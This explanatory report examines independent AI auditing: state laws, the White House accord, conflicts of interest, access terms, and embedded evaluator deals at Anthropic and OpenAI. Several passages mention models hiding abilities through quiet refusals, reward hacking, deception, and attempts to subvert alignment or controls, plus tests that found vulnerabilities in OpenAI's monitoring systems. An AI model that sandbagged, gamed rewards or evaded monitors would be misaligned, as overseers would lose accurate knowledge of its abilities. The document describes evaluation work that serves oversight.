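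AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). To register, auditors must supply information including their accreditations, the laws they audit against and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must keep audit reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Registration should make auditors easier to trace after a bad audit, though it is a much less thorough check than a visit from an accreditation body.

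Both laws apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of how well a model can hack would probably fall outside that definition. Other statutes may create some of the demand for audits. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, signed a day later, requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators.

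SB 813 gives developers one modest incentive to volunteer for an audit. If an AI system causes harm and the victim sues, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Earlier drafts offered developers much stronger protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave them civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also records a draft under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

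The enacted version is better for audit quality because immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the present law, the developer of the mail assistant could show a court its audit, and the victim could reply that the auditor never tested spreadsheets.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

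### The White House accord

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders covers much of what a company-wide security assessment would examine, including whether models break into systems they have no permission to enter. It does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessment, appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The accord is not a law, but according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump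 and Industry Leaders* (2026), its signatories accept that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves.

Desai objects that two companies could both keep this promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a large team access to staff and records, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls to examine only a few of them. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. They could adopt these rules at their regular meetings, but the companies under assessment would then be writing the rules for their own assessors.

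The regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who must undergo assessment | By whom | How often | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of these systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the provider; a notified body in some cases | Before sale and after a substantial change | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of these models | The provider, plus external evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | For each new model, with updates | Information requests, required safeguards, withdrawal or fines |
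| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody under these two laws | Registered auditors or designated organisations | No interval set | Auditors can lose their designation |
| White House accord | The six signatories, by promise | An auditor or evaluator the company works with | No interval set | No legal penalty |

### New York City's experience with a mandatory audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. These audits cover discrimination rather than security, but they show how companies respond when an audit is compulsory.

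For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, and one whose recruiters can overrule the software may decide that it needs no audit. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses software that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem.

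Employers' discretion may also have affected the published results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement. The city department responsible had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates rarely know which software rejected them, so few can complain. Those who tried might not have got through, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls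 to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the law as too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Security law could easily have the same weaknesses. For example, a duty to assess "high-risk" models would achieve little if each developer decided which of its models were high-risk and the regulator relied on complaints from people who did not know about the tests.

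### Whether licensing would entrench weak methods

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sets out eight factors for effective third-party assessment, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Licensing assessors could make this worse if it fixed today's methods in law.

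Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid standards can do harm in a fast-changing field. They cite Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. The test did not account for users cheaply removing the model's safeguards by training it further. If a regulator had made this test the condition for a certificate in 2024, assessors would have had a reason to keep running it and little reason to develop a better one. A legal requirement could also keep public test questions in use for years after models had trained on them.

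Under one proposal, a standing group of independent researchers, housed within the bodies that the AI Act created, would keep the standards up to date. Many of the proposed standards concern the quality of a test rather than its content. Assessors might have to justify their sample size, look for signs that the model had seen the questions before, and record how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. These rules would still be useful after all the attacks in current tests had become obsolete.

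That flexibility makes results harder to compare when each firm invents its own tests, which is partly why Brown wants common benchmarks. Regulators could ask for a small common test that every assessor runs and further tests that each assessor designs. The common test would need frequent replacement.

Licensing can also entrench the firms that already hold a licence. CNITSEC charges a low fee but requires previous experience, which is a problem for a new company that needs the certificate to win its first client. California's law could favour large audit firms over small groups whose main skill is breaking models, because it requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The law also requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

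SB 813 contains a partial remedy by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and practice change. Whether the agency can do so fast enough will depend on its staff, who will need much of the same scarce expertise as the assessors they designate.

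## Independence from the company being assessed

A competent, accredited assessor may still hesitate to report bad news about the company that hired it. An assessor is independent to the extent that the developer cannot reward it for a good result or punish it for a bad one. A developer can gain that power in four ways:

- Ownership and payment. The developer may own part of the assessor or pay its fee. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors recruit some of their experts from AI companies, and that these people often hold shares they cannot sell for some time.
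- Choice of assessor. A developer that picks its own assessor can pick a lenient one and drop a strict one.
- Other business ties. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company, while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, it looked the other way. The promise of a job can have a similar effect on an individual evaluator.
- Retaliation. The developer may sue the assessor, cut off its access or punish employees who helped it.

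An assessor can be independent in some respects but not others. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded but depends on developers for access.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

The usual argument for stricter rules is that the developer chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor softens its findings to be hired again, and readers of the report cannot tell.

Developers choose most of their assessors, but they don't always pay them. METR received no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Newmoney.gr, a Greek business site. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but access is still valuable to an assessor, because a non-profit without any access to developers has little to report and its donors may lose interest.

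An assessor's independence may depend on how much it needs repeat work. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worries that evaluators may fear losing future work if they publish negative findings. But a reputation for strictness can also be good for business, because the developer's customers value a clean report more when it comes from a strict assessor. That works best in a market with many clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an assessor that offends one of them loses a large part of its market.

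METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that findings soften. But METR is unpaid, so this is weak evidence about paid assessors. Better evidence about them comes from other industries. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Assessors might soften findings without lying, by choosing a milder word or ending their attack on the system a day early.

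Readers may eventually find out that an assessor played down a weakness, since other researchers can test a model after its release, and a serious incident will make people reread the old reports. But a failure after a clean report often has an innocent explanation. If a spreadsheet attack hit a customer of the invented mail assistant, the customer would not know whether the assessor had played down the weakness or the attackers had found something new. Exposure can also come too late, as it did for the Enron employees who lost their jobs and pensions.

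A paid assessor is under pressure to favour the developer, so the assessor's criticism deserves more trust than its praise. This doesn't prove that any particular report is too lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when this pressure changes. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system they studied, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

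The system still worked badly. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
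- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

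To calculate the bonus, the researchers divided the difference between the auditor's and the college's readings for each pollutant by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged the results for water and for air, then averaged the two to get a score, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

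In the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

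The researchers tested all the parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the second measurements, a plant could still bribe its auditor. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip some of it.

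### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could also work for AI assessors if an organization had the money and authority to impose them. The fees would need to cover computing power and private test material. Otherwise, assessors would have to run smaller tests or reuse old questions.

The second measurement is harder to copy with AI systems. In Gujarat, the auditors and colleges measured the same substances at the same places with the same methods, so a consistent gap pointed to bad work or dishonesty. With an AI model, a gap may come from a change of version or settings or, as Fathom notes, from chance. Suppose a second assessor makes 400 new attacks on the mail assistant and 36 succeed (9 per cent), compared with 24 (6 per cent) for the first assessor. If both used equally good attacks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.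 A much larger gap might only mean that the second assessor was better at attacking.

Paying two assessors a bonus when their findings agree could do harm. An assessor who found an unusual weakness would lose the bonus if the other missed it, so both would have a reason to stick to familiar attacks.

A second assessor can still answer narrower questions. It can check that the first one ran the tests, rescore the same outputs and repeat the successful attacks on a preserved copy of the same version. If an attack works again, the weakness is real, regardless of who found it. But even full agreement between the two assessors may poorly predict how the system behaves in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the settings of a test.

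Assessors also have difficulty keeping their prompts secret, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can normally see them arrive. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, though the testers still had to trust Google on some points.

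The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to close a plant or have its electricity cut off. The White House accord includes no such penalties, so more truthful reports might change its signatories' behaviour less. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group for evaluators, with members such as METR. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce and Vals AI. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, on five conditions:

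1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. Developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board, and the developer can redact their findings only for limited reasons.
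4. Developers do not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on their funding continuing after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

These conditions still allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee. An evaluator that depended on such a fee would get no bonus for a good report, but it would still want a new contract the next year. The fourth condition is meant to address this, although the letter doesn't specify who would provide the secure funding. Several signatories also run organisations that could gain work from embedding, so their proposals should be examined carefully, but most of the conditions would be sensible whoever proposed them.

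The signatories offer the Forum's standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write down such conditions. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main terms on independence. The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. A checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

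Bak-Coleman thinks these terms leave large gaps. The employment question does not cover people who have recently left a developer, recently consulted for it or are negotiating a job there. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. OpenAI named the company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

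He is right that the checklist should ask about recent and prospective jobs, because asking would take almost no effort. His examples count less against the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts, which could reasonably cover job talks. He cites METR's own disclosures for the talks with Anthropic, so readers of that report could learn that the talks took place, but not whether they affected anyone's judgement.

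### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer no longer selects or pays its assessor | Companies may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | Developers cannot withdraw their money | It needs a law, and the government gains influence |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot shop for a lenient assessor | Few assessors may be qualified for each type of test |
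| Rotation | The assessor cannot count on a long relationship | Each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems |
| Ban on equity | Evaluators do not profit from the developer's success | It may exclude experienced people |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, each contribution would support 20 to 100 evaluators, before computing costs. They want the Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund but an independent non-profit to run it. This separation matters because companies that controlled the fund would collectively choose their own assessors.

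A levy could raise the same money by law. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long run, according to Newmoney.gr, but pays Faculty directly for now because it considers the work urgent. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that state oversight is needed to stop evaluators from becoming financially dependent on developers and approving their systems without proper checks. Public funding also carries a risk, because a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad news about them.

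Random assignment would be less effective in a small field. If only three assessors could test for biological risks, each would expect to assess the same developer again soon. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from dropping an assessor after a bad report, which is probably the most important protection.

Rotating auditors seems less effective on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reports were still common because an auditor who lost one client could use a reputation for leniency to find another.

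A ban on equity is easy to justify for anyone working on the assessment. A long ban on former employees has a bigger drawback, because it would exclude many of the people who know the current models best. For example, a 48-month ban, the period in the PNAS rule, would in December 2026 exclude everyone who had worked for a developer since December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Requiring assessors to disclose recent jobs, with a shorter ban on assessing a former employer, seems a better compromise.

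None of these remedies requires a developer to give assessors access, so a developer could refuse even an excellent assessor chosen by a fund.

### Whether evaluators share too many assumptions

Some critics worry less about money than about evaluators' beliefs and relationships. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports complaints that evaluators, including people at METR, have close ties to effective altruism. This movement seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity. The critics also object to personal ties with AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

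METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

Assessors who fear AI might exaggerate its dangers, and assessors with friends at a company might be too lenient with it. The same group could do both, for example by issuing alarming forecasts about the industry while giving one developer the benefit of the doubt. Neither possibility shows that a particular finding is wrong.

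Shared beliefs probably do the most harm when evaluators decide what to examine. If they all worried mainly about losing control of AI, they might neglect ordinary data theft. The Forum's second condition would help, provided developers also admitted evaluators from outside the movement, such as conventional security firms. The field's small size is a good reason to tolerate some personal ties, but it also makes such ties likely to be common, so disclosure is more important.

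### The dismissals at OpenAI

Protection from retaliation was a concern well before evaluators began working in company offices. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection from retaliation among the barriers facing AI auditors. Many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. These might not cover a developer's own employees, who provide much of the information an evaluator needs.

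Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and believes he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

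OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in a public letter. The leaders also deny that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

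The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with that person. Such messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about privacy. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled.

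Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing the evidence. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks its designs, even to a safety researcher, and would be reluctant to admit outside evaluators if it could not. But if OpenAI used a vague charge to punish contact with METR, the dismissals were the kind of retaliation that makes assessment fail. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who do not know what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less.

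The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight, but so far it has not. It later described a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, and in November it announced its first embedded assessments. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A written rule like this protects the company's secrets, and employees can cite it if a manager later objects to a conversation with an evaluator.

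## Access to models, records and staff

Even an assessor with no ties to the developer can report only on what it gets to examine, and the developer usually decides what to share. A developer may withhold material to protect customers' privacy or to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider often can't tell which reason applies.

### What a developer can share

Access takes several forms, and a developer can grant one while withholding another.

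- Queries. The assessor sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. This is black-box access.
- Versions without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. For a test, they can supply a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse, and switch the filters off.
- Visible reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Ordinary users often see only a summary.
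- Model internals. These include activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. A partial view is grey-box access. White-box access is complete and lets the assessor train the model further.
- Records, such as training data, internal test results, incident logs and descriptions of safeguards.
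- Staff, who can explain the records and mention things that nobody wrote down.
- Time to design tests, run them and investigate odd results.

For an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (which, as the name suggests, lacks the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on the evaluation.

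When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this evidence, because readers could not check them.

### Three proposed levels

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what qualifies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they believe match the Code's different standards.

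| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

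Access also varies in length. Some evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week and some get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The levels give assessors and developers a short way to describe an arrangement, which should make reports easier to compare. They are harder to use to decide how much access a new model requires, because someone must first judge whether its abilities have taken a "significant jump" or a "step change", which is partly what the evaluation is supposed to find out. A developer that underestimated its model might offer AL1 and never learn of the mistake.

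### How a refusal can hide an ability

In a hypothetical assessment, an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computers by giving it 50 tasks, each with a practice server that has a known flaw. The developer has promised stronger protections if the model succeeds in at least half of them.

The evaluator first tests the released version through ordinary queries. The model refuses 40 of the 50 tasks, attempts the other ten and completes six. If refusals count as failures, the success rate is 12 per cent and the developer adds no protections. The evaluator then gets a version that doesn't refuse, which attempts all 50 tasks and completes 30, or 60 per cent.

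The 12 per cent was a false negative, because the model had a dangerous ability that the test failed to detect. A criminal who found a wording that avoided the refusals could have used that ability in full.

Scoring only the ten attempts would also have given 60 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The model may also have refused the most harmful tasks, which would make the ten it attempted unrepresentative. Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits on the public version can also keep the number of tests too low for a statistically significant result.

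Access to a model's raw chain of thought helps evaluators detect hidden refusals. A model may give a useless answer without openly declining, which makes its low score look like inability. If its chain of thought contains a correct plan and a decision not to use it, the evaluator knows that the score understates the model's ability.

Log-probabilities can reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. If a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question 2 per cent of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. An attacker who asks 200 times will very probably get it at least once. Log-probabilities show the evaluator the 2 per cent directly.

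More access can also prevent false positives, which overstate the danger. Suppose a setup mistake had left 11 of the 50 practice servers open to anyone, and the model got into all 11. Without those tasks, it scores 19 out of 39, or 49 per cent, just under the developer's threshold. An evaluator with four weeks could read the transcripts and find the mistake, while one with three days might miss it and report 60 per cent.

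Evaluators still need the released version as well, because only that one shows how much protection the safeguards give.

### What developers risk by opening up

Access that improves a test can also help a thief or a competitor. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a real cyberattack, and an evaluator with access to log-probabilities could work out details of the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Logs of real use can contain private messages that customers never agreed to show an assessor.

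Attackers also target evaluators. In an August 2026 update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its public-facing computers. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The theft did little harm because anyone can pay to use public models, but a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more serious.

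Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can reduce the risk with technical controls and methods that other industries already use. They are probably right about most documents and short-term accounts. A small chance of theft matters more for model weights, because a developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key. But few tests require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. An evaluator can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

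Giving assessors access also takes staff time to set up accounts, find records and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A permanent contact person and standard terms would reduce this burden.

### Secure arrangements for outside access

Hurel and colleagues developed a framework for these risks with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. They name seven categories of risk:

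- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromise of login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended.

A matrix gives a severity rating for each combination of these categories and six types of access. A developer can then choose protections that suit the access it grants, rather than refuse everything that sounds sensitive. The protections may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

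They follow familiar security principles. For the invented hacking test, "least privilege" would mean an account that can query only the two versions of the model. "Time-bound access" would close the account on the last day. Under "data minimisation", the developer would remove customers' names from any transcripts it shared. To "assume breach", it would plan as if someone had already stolen the evaluator's password, perhaps by limiting queries and recording each one. "Proportionality" would justify stricter rules for someone who needs to retrain the model.

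Other tools could let an evaluator run a calculation on secret data without seeing it. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from the machine's operator. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before people can rely on them at scale.

Least privilege works well when everyone knows in advance what evaluators will need, but less well when evaluators are looking for problems nobody has noticed, because they can't request records they don't know exist. This is the main practical argument for embedding evaluators in the company, where they can come across such records or hear about them from staff.

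### Anthropic's three tiers

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 divide outside evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, gives evaluators access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

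METR's six-person team can use Anthropic's internal systems roughly as the company's own risk-assessment staff do, but it can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

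Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

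### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor has different tasks and terms.

METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can query saved copies of the model from different stages of the run, and examine transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the systems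 that monitor OpenAI's models. In an earlier such test, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

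Transluce will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

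Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation rather than an independent check.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI compare as follows.

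| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, code, data and training results, for agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
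| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No veto on findings | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
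| Public comment on redactions | Can dispute them | Can explain their effect on its conclusions | Can say whether they affected its conclusions |

The redaction clauses probably matter most. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request the removal of "non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded assessor learns. Anthropic's grounds for redaction are narrower. Apollo has some protection because OpenAI may not redact findings or withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but a developer can usually find another reason for a redaction, such as security.

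Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a different gap. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the board committee would get the full report but the public would not learn of it. The public would at least not have used that model, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that internal testing can still harm outsiders.

### The complaint about OpenAI's terms

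Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and considers all four assessors credible, but thinks it falls short of the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

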